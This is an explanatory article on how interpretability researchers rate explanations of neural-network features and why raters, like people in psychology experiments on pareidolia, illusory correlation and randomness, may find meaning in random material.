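# Why people find meaning in random features, and what that implies for interpretability ratings

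## What is a feature explanation, and how is it rated?

A feature explanation is a short text, such as "deadlines for payment", that describes which inputs activate some quantity inside a neural network. Such explanations are part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers now produce millions of them, usually by having one language model describe the insides of another. A person or a model then rates how well each explanation fits the quantity's behaviour. These ratings can be wrong because people readily see patterns in random material, and a rater who sees a pattern where none exists will approve a meaningless explanation.

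### Neurons, directions and latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the layer's activations. The model learns to compute these numbers during training, so nobody chose what any of them should stand for. Engineers know every arithmetic step but cannot say why the steps produce the behaviour they observe. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the AI company Anthropic's summary of its own research, compares this difficulty to the one neuroscientists face with the brain.

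A feature is a quantity computed inside the network whose activation researchers take to track some property of the input, such as whether the text is in Hebrew. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, which is one of the numbers the network computes, but a neuron often doesn't track just one property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, defined in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

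A property that no single neuron represents may be represented by a combination of several. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction is a vector in that space, and an input's score on it is the dot product of the vector and the input's activations, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A single neuron corresponds to a vector with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition to study BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence with 768 numbers. A direction defined this way need not mean anything. Even a vector of random numbers gives every sentence a score, so it also has a list of top-scoring sentences that somebody can try to interpret.

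To find directions that do carry meaning, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large set. The units are called latents. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, the SAE approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is latent i's direction, and fᵢ(x) is how active that latent is on the input x. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and activity, and the penalty on activity pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 latents from a layer of 512 neurons, including one for Hebrew script and one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

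A latent has no label at first, so anyone who wants to use it to monitor or steer a model first needs to know what it tracks. Anthropic describes monitoring and steering as the long-term hope of this work. OpenAI has similarly argued that a model's outputs alone may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. A good explanation should therefore pick out the inputs that produce high activation and exclude those that do not.

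### From examples to a score

Suppose an SAE on some language model contains a latent that nobody has looked at yet. A researcher runs the model over a large collection of text, records how active the latent is at every token, and pulls out the top-activating examples, the passages where it is most active:

- "The tenant shall pay the rent *by* the first of each month."
- "All outstanding fees must be settled *by* 30 June."
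- "Return the form with your deposit *by* Friday."

The italics mark the active token. An explainer, which may be a person but is now usually a language model, reads the passages and writes "deadlines for payment". A scorer, also a person or a model, then reads this explanation and some new passages, without seeing the activations, and predicts where the latent will be active. The passages are new because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, a score computed on the passages used to write the explanation would reward overfitting.

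| New passage | Scorer's prediction | Real activation |
|---|---|---|
| The balance is payable by 1 March. | active | 7.2 |
| Send your cheque by Monday. | active | 6.5 |
| She had finished the painting by noon. | inactive | 5.1 |
| Your rent is due on the first. | active | 0 |
| They walked by the river. | inactive | 0 |
| Goats eat almost anything. | inactive | 0 |

The scorer is right on four of the six passages, and flipping a coin would average three. The two mistakes help show that this latent is active on "by" before a point in time, whatever has to happen by then. The top examples were all about money only because the text collection happened to contain many contracts. If the researcher had tested only the first two passages and the last two, the explanation would have earned a perfect score.

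Real pipelines follow the same steps at scale. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) collected activations over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent. When they chose only the passages that activated the latent most strongly, the explanations were concise and specific but missed much of its weaker activity. Choosing passages from the whole range of activation produced explanations that covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

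### Four ratings

The oldest way to rate a feature is to have a person judge whether its top-activating examples share a pattern. Often the rater also sees a proposed explanation and judges whether it fits the examples, which Oikarinen and colleagues call perhaps the most common check. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators ten sentences at a time and accepted any shared property as a pattern, including a topic, a phrase or similar length. The annotators did not know whether the sentences were a feature's top-activating examples or a random sample. Paulo and colleagues used a four-point scale, from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single blinded annotator followed a rubric that included confidence and specificity. The annotator looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because many polysemantic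 neurons seem to have one meaning when a rater sees only the top examples.

In simulation, the scorer doesn't judge the explanation directly but uses it to predict how strongly the feature is active at each token of a passage. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer, and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that a little over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

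The scorer has an easier task in detection, which is to decide from the explanation whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. The table above is a small detection test. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the right ones are marked. For the invented latent, marking "by" in the sentence about the painting would be correct and marking "painting" would be wrong. An explanation that names the right token but ignores its context can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. For example, "the word *by*" also covers a walk by the river. Paulo and colleagues, who proposed both tests, estimate that they cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, which matters because one SAE can have millions of latents.

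### What a high rating can mean

A rater may give an explanation a high rating because they have correctly recognised that the feature tracks the property the explanation names.

It may also mean that the examples share a property that has little to do with the feature's role in the network, as the contracts did in the invented case. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a real example in neuron 221 of BERT's final layer. On a dataset of Quora questions, its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia text, they opened with dates and recounted historical events, and in a collection of novels, they had characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have persuaded a careful reader that the neuron represented what its sentences shared. The sentences were alike, but that didn't show what the neuron represented. Even a description that holds up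 on every dataset doesn't establish the feature's role, because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network need not use a feature that words describe well.

The pattern may also exist only in the rater's reading. A rater who is told that a network grouped passages about a cathedral, a tax refund, a football transfer and a goat may soon find "things of value" a reasonable label. Explanations are short and general, and a general enough phrase fits almost anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues list annotator error among the sources of the illusion they describe, along with dataset peculiarities and BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together.

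The rating in the results table can be the same in each of these cases. Asking more raters does not necessarily help, because raters can agree and still be wrong. Reliability is agreement between judges or between repeated measurements, while validity is whether a measurement tracks what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this distinction for AI evaluations in general, using reliability to describe only the consistency of the scoring. If ten raters all see payment deadlines in the contracts, their ratings are perfectly reliable but wrong about the latent. The same caution applies to agreement between people and machines. Across 81 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations with human ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These automated scores can therefore replace human raters to a fair degree, but they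 may be wrong where the humans are wrong. A convincing page of top examples offers the weakest kind of validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists as face validity, meaning that the result looks plausible.

According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), formal checks of validity began in psychological testing because psychologists needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Projective tests, in which an examiner judges a person's character from their responses to inkblots or other ambiguous material, are a useful comparison for feature explanations because in both cases a trained judge finds meaning in material that can be read in many ways. Psychologists have spent decades checking examiners' readings against independent facts, while interpretability researchers have only begun to check feature explanations this way.

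### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory supplies the arithmetic for telling a perceptive rater from a credulous one. It applies whenever a judge has to separate two kinds of item, signal and noise, on imperfect evidence. For a rater looking at sets of passages there are four possible outcomes:

| | Rater reports a pattern | Rater reports no pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern present (signal) | hit | miss |
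| No pattern (noise) | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of signal items where the rater reports a pattern, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise items where the rater reports one. Both rates depend on the rater's sensitivity, which is how well their impressions distinguish signal from noise, and on their criterion, which is how strong an impression has to be before they report a pattern. A laxer criterion raises both rates.

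The usual measure of sensitivity is d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell signal from noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the criterion as c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is negative for a rater inclined to say yes. According to the paper, d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from signal and noise both follow normal curves of equal spread.

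A hypothetical experiment shows why it matters to separate sensitivity from bias. The rates come from a memory example in Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026). An experimenter prepares 200 sets of passages, 100 that share a hidden property and 100 filled at random. Anna reports a pattern in 84 of the real sets and 16 of the random ones. Ben reports one in 98 of the real sets and 50 of the random ones. Their sensitivity is nearly identical (d′ is about 2 for both), but Anna's c is 0 and Ben's is about −1. Without the random sets, Ben's 98% looks better than Anna's 84%, and a third rater who reports a pattern in every set beats them both with 100%. Wixted calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of item and then compute accuracy.

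A study that asks raters only about learned features makes this mistake. With real features, the top row of the table also stays uncertain, because nobody knows which latents truly have a single meaning. The bottom row is easier to fill, because a researcher can slip in sets of randomly chosen passages and count how often raters find a meaning in them.

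## Why do people see patterns in random material?

Someone who finds a theme in ten randomly chosen passages is making an error that psychologists call apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful connections between unrelated things. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word in a 1958 book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. He used it for patients who saw connections everywhere without reason and felt that these had some abnormal meaning, often about themselves. The word now also covers milder cases, such as a gambler who sees a trend in roulette results. *Pareidolia in a Built Environment as a Complex Phenomenological Ambiguous Stimuli* describes this looser sense as an excess of sensitivity that leads people to find patterns in random connections. Illusory correlation, in which people perceive a link that the data do not support, is closely related.

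Pareidolia, the perceptual form of apophenia, is seeing or hearing something familiar in material that does not contain it, such as a face in a cloud. Most people who see the face know that it is only a cloud, but this harmless form may have something in common with clinical forms. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) showed 82 healthy adults photographs of clouds, woods and manufactured objects, most of which contained a shape resembling a face, an animal or a body. People who spotted more of these shapes also tended to score higher on a questionnaire about delusional ideas (rank correlation 0.36). Their false alarms on pure visual noise showed no such link, so a readiness to see patterns may not be a single trait.

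### When a false alarm costs little

One explanation is that people use a lax criterion, meaning they need little evidence to decide that a pattern is real. *Why Randomness Doesn't Feel Random*, in Behavioral Scientist, retells the evolutionary version, in which a hunter-gatherer hears a rustle in the bushes. Running from what turns out to be the wind wastes a little energy, but ignoring a predator may be fatal.

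Suppose that a predator caused the rustle with probability p, that a miss costs M and that a false alarm costs F. Staying put then costs pM on average and running costs (1 − p)F, so running is the better choice whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/101, or about 1%. An animal that runs whenever a rustle has a 2% chance of being a predator is behaving sensibly, even though it is wrong 98 times out of 100. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko built a simple mathematical model of this idea in 2008. According to the Spanish site escepticos.es, natural selection can produce superstitious behaviour in this model, and the behaviour can outlast the reason for it.

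The model shows why a lax criterion could have evolved, but not that people apply one to inkblots or sentences. There is evidence, however, that the criterion shifts with the material. In *Have you really seen this illusory face before?*, people were more likely to say they had seen a picture before if it contained an illusory face, and the effect grew with the strength of the illusion. The apparent meaning lowered their criterion without improving their sensitivity, since they remembered these pictures no better than others. When shown two new pictures and asked which one they had seen, they tended to pick the one with the illusory face.

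A person who rates feature explanations faces different consequences from the hunter-gatherer. A wrong explanation may mislead whoever relies on it later, but it seldom harms the rater. Answering "no pattern", however, can feel like not having tried hard enough.

### Expecting to find something

People see more in noise when they expect something to be there. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), Gosselin and Schyns showed observers only white noise, which has no structure. The observers firmly believed they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another.

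The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The Hidden Face Within*, describes a later experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns (2012). Five volunteers each looked at more than 10,000 grids of random black and white squares after being told that half of the grids hid a face. They reported seeing a face in 44% of the grids, and all five were shocked to learn afterwards that there had never been one. For each volunteer, the researchers averaged the grids the volunteer had accepted and subtracted the average of those the volunteer had rejected. If the answers had nothing to do with the images, the result should be featureless. For two volunteers it was a fairly clear face with eyes, nose and mouth, for two others it was a vaguer face, and for the fifth it was hardly a face at all. The faces differed between volunteers. Most of the volunteers had been picking out grids that happened to resemble their own idea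 of a face.

In a well-known experiment by Liu, Li and colleagues, *Seeing Jesus in toast* (2014), 20 participants looked for faces in noisy images, starting with faces that were easy to see and moving on to harder ones. The researchers then showed them only noise, but led them to believe that half of the images still contained a face. Participants reported a face in 34% of these images, and in a matching task with letters, they reported a letter in 38%.

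Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) had already used a similar design with 699 students in *Faces in the mist*. After three training blocks, the last pure noise, each student judged 480 noise images made of randomly placed blobs. The researchers warned the students that the task would get very hard, assured them that people can be quite accurate even when they feel they are guessing, and told them to answer "yes" about half the time. The students reported faces in 32% of the images in one experiment, letters in 36% in another, and faces in 36% in a third, where every image had an oval drawn on it. Afterwards a few students said they had guessed the trick, but the vast majority were convinced that some of the images contained targets.

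These rates don't necessarily show how often people saw a face, because a participant who sees nothing but believes that half the images contain one has good reason to guess "yes" sometimes. Rieth's students had in effect been told how often to say "yes", and they said it less often than that. Lhotka and colleagues reused the images from *Seeing Jesus in toast* but told people only that the targets would be very hard to see, without giving a percentage. The false-alarm rate dropped to about 10%, and 30% of the participants had no false alarms in the pure-noise block.

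| Experiment | Participants | What the experimenters told them | "Yes" answers to pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Gosselin and Schyns | 5 | Half of the grids hide a face | 44% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | Half of the images contain a face (or a letter) | 34% (faces), 38% (letters) |
| Rieth and colleagues | 699 | Answer "yes" about half the time | 32% to 36% |
| Lhotka and colleagues | 82 | The targets will be very hard to see | about 10% |

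The wording may not explain the whole drop, since monitors and testing conditions differed between the laboratories. Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020), in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, tested the effect of wording more directly. They told one group that faces would appear about 50% of the time and asked another to answer "yes" only if they thought they had seen a face. They found only weak evidence that the second group reported fewer faces, as the data were 1.7 times as likely if the instructions had an effect as if they had none.

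People in these experiments probably see some of the faces they report and only say they see others. Salge and colleagues found that people with more vivid mental imagery reported more faces, and some participants described specific faces, such as Einstein's or an ape's, that the training pictures could not have supplied. Brain scans from Liu's experiment, which the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast* summarises, suggest that a region involved in recognising faces plays a special part in seeing illusory ones. But *Illusory face detection in pure noise images* (2019) reported that the face regions were active in only four of nine people scanned during a similar task. The researchers suspected that the other five had given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

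The brain detects faces so quickly that seeing them in random material may be a reflex, but people also see letters and stripes. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* contrasts the theory that people actively interpret an ambiguous image as a face with the theory that a reflex for detecting faces misfires. An advantage at the edge of vision, where people cannot inspect an image closely, favours the reflex theory. But Liu's participants reported letters slightly more often than faces, and no such reflex evolved for letters. In *Expectation Cues and False Percepts Generate Stimulus-Specific Activity in Distinct Layers* (2023), people confidently reported a striped pattern on 36% of the trials that contained only noise. Cues about which pattern to expect did not affect these false percepts. Their beliefs about the task as a whole may have mattered more.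 On average, they thought that 14% of the trials contained only noise, when 50% did.

Asking a rater what ten passages have in common similarly suggests that they share something.

### Does losing control make it worse?

A more contested proposal is that people look for patterns to regain a sense of order. Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, reported that people who lacked control saw more images in noise, formed more illusory correlations from stock-market information, and were more prone to superstitions and conspiracy theories. In one experiment, described in Discover magazine, the researchers made half of the volunteers feel powerless by marking their answers right or wrong at random. Everyone then looked for faint images in grainy pictures, half of which contained only random dots. Both groups found the real images, but the powerless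 group also saw images in 43% of the empty pictures. In other experiments, participants wrote about a situation in which they had no control. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that when these participants then read about an employee who missed a promotion, they were more likely to blame private conversations between colleagues and the boss. Letting people affirm their own values weakened the effect, which the researchers took as a sign that people were motivated to see patterns.

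Other researchers later tried to replicate the effect and failed, so it is not safe to rely on it. Even if they had succeeded, the 43% would not be strong evidence by itself, because Smith's five volunteers reached 44% without being made to feel powerless, and the difference between Liu's rates and Lhotka's shows how much such figures can vary between laboratories.

### Why randomness is hard to recognise

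People can also see patterns in random material because they have the wrong idea of what randomness looks like. Behavioral Scientist describes how the journalist Steven Levy noticed so much Steely Dan on his iPod's shuffle setting that he asked Steve Jobs whether it was truly random. Jobs said it was and got an engineer on the phone to confirm it. When Levy wrote about this, readers replied with similar suspicions, prompted by coincidences such as two Bob Dylan songs in a row from a collection of thousands.

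Experiments with coin flips show the same misconception. People who make up a random sequence repeat heads or tails too rarely, and the sequences they judge most random switch between the two 60% or 70% of the time, although a fair coin switches only half the time. Williams and Griffiths argue in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?* (2013) that even a judge with no misconceptions would make many errors, because a random process is a special case of a systematic one. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, while a coin with an unknown bias may have any chance from 0% to 100%, including 51%. Almost anything the fair coin produces could therefore have come from a biased one.

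The argument compares two hypotheses about some data d: h₀, that the coin is fair, and h₁, that its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The strength of the evidence is the log likelihood ratio,

LLR = ln [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₀)]

which is positive if the data favour a biased coin and negative if they favour a fair one. For ten flips, the calculation is short. A fair coin gives exactly k heads with probability C(10, k)/1024, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to arrange k heads among ten flips. Under h₁, each of the eleven possible counts from 0 to 10 has the same probability, 1/11.

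| Heads in ten flips | If the coin is fair | If its bias is unknown | LLR | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 9.1% | −1.0 | fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 20.5% | 9.1% | −0.8 | fair coin, 2.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 9.1% | 0.7 | biased coin, 2.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 4.5 | biased coin, 93 to 1 |

Ten heads in ten flips is strong evidence that a coin is biased, but no result is strong evidence that it is fair, since even a five-five split favours the fair coin by less than 3 to 1. A judge who always picks the likelier hypothesis will call the coin biased at two heads or fewer and at eight or more, which correctly identifies 55% of the biased coins but mislabels 11% of the fair ones. Calling coins with three or seven heads biased as well raises those rates to 73% and 34%.

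To test whether this difficulty explains real errors, Williams and Griffiths divided 120 students into three groups and showed each student 50 sequences of 40 flips. One group decided whether each coin was fair or biased. Another decided whether it leaned towards heads or tails (a 70% chance of one or the other), which is easier because typical sequences from the two coins look quite different. The third group answered the same heads-or-tails question, but saw sequences chosen to give no more evidence than the fair-or-biased group had. This group never had to think about a random coin, so it should have done well if a poor grasp of randomness caused the errors. It did about as badly as the fair-or-biased group, and both did much worse than the group with the easy sequences. The students' answers also followed the evidence closely, with correlations above 0.9 between the share of students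 choosing a hypothesis and the probability the model gave it.

Misconceptions still matter, as a further experiment showed. People judged whether each flip depended on the one before it, a question about which they have well-known wrong intuitions, and the weakness of the evidence added to the effect of those intuitions. The statistical argument also applies to sets of passages, though less exactly. A very mixed set could come from a feature with no meaning or from one with a broad meaning that the rater has not yet guessed. The rater can never rule out the second possibility from the set, and so always has a reason to keep looking.

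### The hot hand

Researchers misjudge randomness too, and in one famous case they did so while studying other people's misjudgements. Basketball fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely than usual to score again. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky tested this in 1985 and concluded that chance could explain the streaks. *Do Steph Curry and Klay Thompson Have Hot Hands?* (2017) reports that Red Auerbach, the president of the Boston Celtics, dismissed the study, saying "I couldn't care less", but academics took great interest in it. The finding fitted what Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had called the law of small numbers, people's tendency to draw conclusions from a few observations.

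One of the study's tests compared how often players scored after a run of hits with how often they scored after a run of misses. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2019), Miller and Sanjurjo proved that the two rates should differ on average even if there is no hot hand, though it seems obvious that they should be equal. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. For each of the eight equally likely sequences, we can look at the flips that come straight after a head and work out what share of them are heads.

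| Sequence | Flips after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | ½ |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Across all the sequences, eight flips follow a head and four of them are heads, as expected from a fair coin. But the average of the six shares is 2.5/6, or about 42%, because averaging by sequence gives the two heads in HHH no more weight than the single tail in THT. The same bias makes a player with no hot hand seem to shoot worse after a run of hits. The players in the 1985 study did about equally well after hits and after misses, so this suggests they did have hot hands. Miller and Sanjurjo found that correcting for the bias reversed the study's conclusion.

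It is still unclear how strong the hot hand effect is. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019), Ritzwoller and Romano calculated that shooting experiments need far more data to measure it usefully. In the one experiment whose data they could obtain, the evidence against randomness came from a single shooter. Fans may well exaggerate the hot hand, but the standard proof that they had imagined it relied for more than thirty years on a wrong idea of what chance would produce.

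### One pattern out of a hundred

In all these experiments, people were looking for one kind of pattern, such as a face or a streak. A person who reads passages to find out what they share will accept any pattern, so a chance match is far more likely.

Suppose that there are 100 properties a reader might notice in a sentence, such as a colour, a number or a question, and that each occurs independently in 5% of sentences. The reader sees ten random sentences, as many as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw at a time, and counts a property as a pattern if at least three of the ten have it. For any given property, the chances of finding it in none, one or two of the sentences are

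P(0) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.5987

P(1) = 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.3151

P(2) = 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.0746

These add up to about 0.9885, so the probability that at least three sentences have the property is about 1.15%. If the reader had named the property in advance, finding it three times would be surprising. But the probability that none of the 100 properties appears in three or more sentences is 0.9885¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.31, so there is about a 69% chance that at least one appears often enough to count as a pattern.

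A stricter reader could require four sentences out of ten to have the property. The probability that a given property meets this standard falls to about 0.1%, and the probability that at least one of 100 properties meets it falls to about 10%. But if the reader can think of 1,000 properties, the probability that at least one meets it goes back up to 64%.

Real properties are not independent. Sentences about rent often mention money and dates too, and this overlap leaves fewer separate chances for a coincidental match. But readers add chances when they make up a property after seeing the sentences, or stretch one to cover a few more of them. A new random sample exposes most of these coincidences, because a property that matched by chance has only a 1.15% probability of appearing in three of the next ten sentences. The check works only if the reader does not adjust the original explanation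 to fit the new sentences.

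## Why do people trust an interpretation that is wrong?

People often keep believing in a chance pattern after new evidence counts against it. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some students they were doing very well and others they were doing badly, then admitted to having made up the scores in advance. Students given good scores still rated their own ability higher than students given bad scores did.

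Clinical psychologists kept trusting some of their tests in much the same way. Chapman and Chapman (1982), in *Test results are what you think they are*, cite a survey in which the two most widely used psychological tests were the Rorschach inkblot test and the Draw-a-Person test. Clinicians used such tests to help decide whether to commit a patient to a mental hospital or whether someone was a suicide risk. In the Draw-a-Person test, the patient draws a person and the clinician looks for signs of personality or illness in the drawing. Many studies had failed to confirm the signs listed in the test's manuals, but clinicians kept using those signs. In the 1960s Loren and Jean Chapman, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin, set out to explain why.

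### Signs in drawings and inkblots

For a study published in 1967, the Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. The clinicians largely agreed. *Illusory Correlation*, by Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, reports that 91% linked unusual eyes with suspiciousness and 82% linked a large or emphasised head with intelligence.

The Chapmans then showed a series of drawings to undergraduates who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had mentioned, and the Chapmans assigned them to the drawings at random, so the drawings contained no information about the symptoms. After a single sitting, the Chapmans asked the students which features had gone with which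 symptom. The students named the same signs that the clinicians believed they had learned from experience, including unusual eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for worries about manliness.

The likely reason is that the signs seem to fit the traits they are supposed to indicate. People think of a suspicious person as watchful and of intelligence as something in the head, so these links come to mind whether or not the drawings support them. The Chapmans called the result an illusory correlation. The term also covers reports that exaggerate a real link or reverse its direction.

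Looking at the drawings for longer did not weaken the illusion. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) reports that the students in the first experiment saw each drawing for 30 seconds. The illusion was just as strong when other students went through the drawings once a day for three days, and it was no weaker when students could study each drawing for as long as they liked. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports that the illusion persisted even when the true correlation was negative, meaning that the supposed sign was less common among people with the symptom than among others.

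In 1969 the Chapmans published a similar study of the Rorschach test, using the signs by which clinicians claimed to recognise homosexual men. Clinicians regarded this as an ordinary question of diagnosis because American psychiatry classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Most of the clinicians who answered the Chapmans' questions named responses that mentioned the anus, genitals, women's clothing or a figure of uncertain sex. Research had not supported these signs, but it had given some support to two less obvious ones, which clinicians rarely mentioned. These were seeing a threatening or monstrous figure on the fourth card and seeing an animal with human characteristics on the fifth.

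The Chapmans again gave undergraduates responses paired with statements about the people who had supposedly made them, with no correlation between the two. The students reported the same signs as the clinicians, which seemed to fit but had no support in the data. Tversky and Kahneman note that this illusion also kept judges from detecting relationships that were really there. For example, seeing a monster on a card does not bring sexual orientation to mind, so nobody thought to look for the connection.

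### The handwriting experiments

The Chapmans asked their students which features went with a symptom, and the question implied that some did. The students may have noticed no link and made a plausible guess, like participants who report faces in noise because an experimenter has told them that half the images contain one. King and Koehler designed their experiments on graphology, the practice of judging character from handwriting, partly to address this problem.

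Researchers collected 40 handwritten copies of the same cooking recipe and paired each at random with an invented personality profile. They warned 78 psychology students that some or all of the handwriting features might reveal nothing about personality, then gave them 15 minutes with the collection. Each student then made 84 judgements, such as whether people with large handwriting tended to be modest or egotistical, on a scale whose midpoint, zero, meant "no difference".

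Half of the students saw a version with every personality score reversed, so that the most modest writer became the most egotistical. The two groups' average judgements were still very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. They would have been unrelated or opposed if the students had relied on what they saw. The students' average judgement also agreed with the graphologists on all six links that the researchers had taken from graphology books, such as the link between upward-sloping writing and optimism.

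To find out where the judgements came from, King and Koehler asked another 80 students to rate how similar words such as "fast" and "impulsive" were in meaning, without mentioning handwriting. These ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the first group's average judgements. The first group seems to have reported how well the words went together.

Some students may still have felt obliged to report a correlation after 84 questions. In a second experiment, with 58 students, King and Koehler built four almost perfect correlations (0.95 or more) into the collection, so that anyone who wanted to report one had real ones to choose from. Two agreed with graphology and two contradicted it, and a second version of the collection swapped them. The table averages the published results for the two ends of each scale. A score of 4 would be the strongest possible judgement in the direction of the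 data, and a negative score means that the students reported the opposite of what they had been shown.

| Handwriting and trait | Data agree with graphology | Data contradict graphology |
|---|---|---|
| Size and egotism | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Spacing and extroversion | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Slope and optimism | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Speed and impulsiveness | 2.0 | −1.6 |

When fast writers were almost always the cautious ones, the students still reported that fast writers were impulsive. King and Koehler suggest two reasons why the students did worst on speed. "Fast" and "impulsive" were the closest pair in meaning, and writing speed is hard to judge from the page, which makes it easier for people to see what they expect. They add that people could generally tell which way the correlation ran for the other pairs, but their data only weakly support this, since the averages for spacing and slope are close to zero.

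Someone with good reason to expect a link should combine the earlier evidence with the new rather than abandon the belief after a few odd cases. But these students had no earlier evidence about handwriting, just a feeling that the words matched, and King and Koehler had told them to judge only from the collection. Forty cases with a correlation of 0.98 should have outweighed that feeling.

### Why experience does not correct the error

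A practising clinician sees far more cases than these students did, so it is natural to expect that experience would expose a false sign. It can do so only if the clinician keeps track of the right cases. Suppose that a clinician has tested 100 patients, with these results:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual eyes in the drawing | A: 12 | B: 18 |
| Ordinary eyes in the drawing | C: 28 | D: 42 |

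The clinician can recall a dozen suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes, which feels like plenty of support. But 12 of the 30 patients who drew unusual eyes were suspicious, or 40%, and so were 28 of the 70 who drew ordinary eyes, also 40%, so the eyes give no information about whether a patient is suspicious. Seeing this requires all four cells. Watts and colleagues report that people rely mainly on cell A, the suspicious patients who drew unusual eyes, because cases that fit an expectation are more memorable than things that failed to happen. Ruth Beyth-Marom reviewed the research on how adults understand correlation and found agreement across almost all studies that people do not use the two percentages as they should.

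Seeing more cases of the same kind doesn't necessarily correct a wrong interpretation. In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (2019), volunteers judged how well a drug worked from the records of patients who recovered equally often with and without it. The false impression that the drug worked persisted when the number of patients rose from 48 to 288. In earlier research on stereotypes, the error faded after longer training in one study and persisted in another.

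Feedback may not correct a wrong interpretation. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) asked people to guess which of two social groups a good or bad action came from. They came to associate the larger group with whichever kind of action was more common overall, whether or not they learned the right answer after each guess.

Professional training may even strengthen the associations. Dowling and Graham (1976) repeated the Chapmans' procedure with ten descriptions of behaviour and the scales of the MMPI, a long questionnaire used to assess mental disorders. No description was more likely to appear with one scale than with another. According to Watts and colleagues, undergraduates still reported a link for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the test reported one for nine. The graduate students had presumably learned what each scale was supposed to measure,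 so they had more expectations to impose on the material and were not necessarily worse observers.

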